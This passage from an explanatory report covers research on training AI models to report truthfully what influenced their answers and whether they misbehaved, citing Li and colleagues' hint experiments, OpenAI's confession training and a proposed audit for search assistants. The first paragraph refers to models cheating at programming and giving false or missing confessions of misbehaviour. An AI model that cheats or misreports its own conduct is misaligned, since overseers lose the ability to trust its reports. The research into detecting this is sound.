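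The experiments on trained models guard against false reports to different degrees. About half of Li and colleagues' examples contained a hint that made no difference, so a model that always claimed an influence would often have been wrong. In OpenAI's tests, when a model had not misbehaved, its confession usually denied the misbehaviour or did not mention it, both before and after training. For the cheating programmer, the limit on D kept false alarms low. None of these experiments measured false reports about real search results.

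### Use in search and shopping

No company is publicly known to use any of these methods in a deployed search or recommendation product. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues were looking forward to testing confessions at a larger scale. They noted that the judge can grade confessions without correct answers to compare them with, so OpenAI could add the training to all its ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI was also still investigating training models to produce informative traces when it released Astra.

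A company that runs a search assistant could start with Li and colleagues' method. It could rerun a sample of questions with one page or one of the company's instructions removed, along with any duplicates, and train a copy of its model to predict the results. Outside auditors could then choose new questions, have the company run the same experiments, and publish how often the copy's predictions were wrong.
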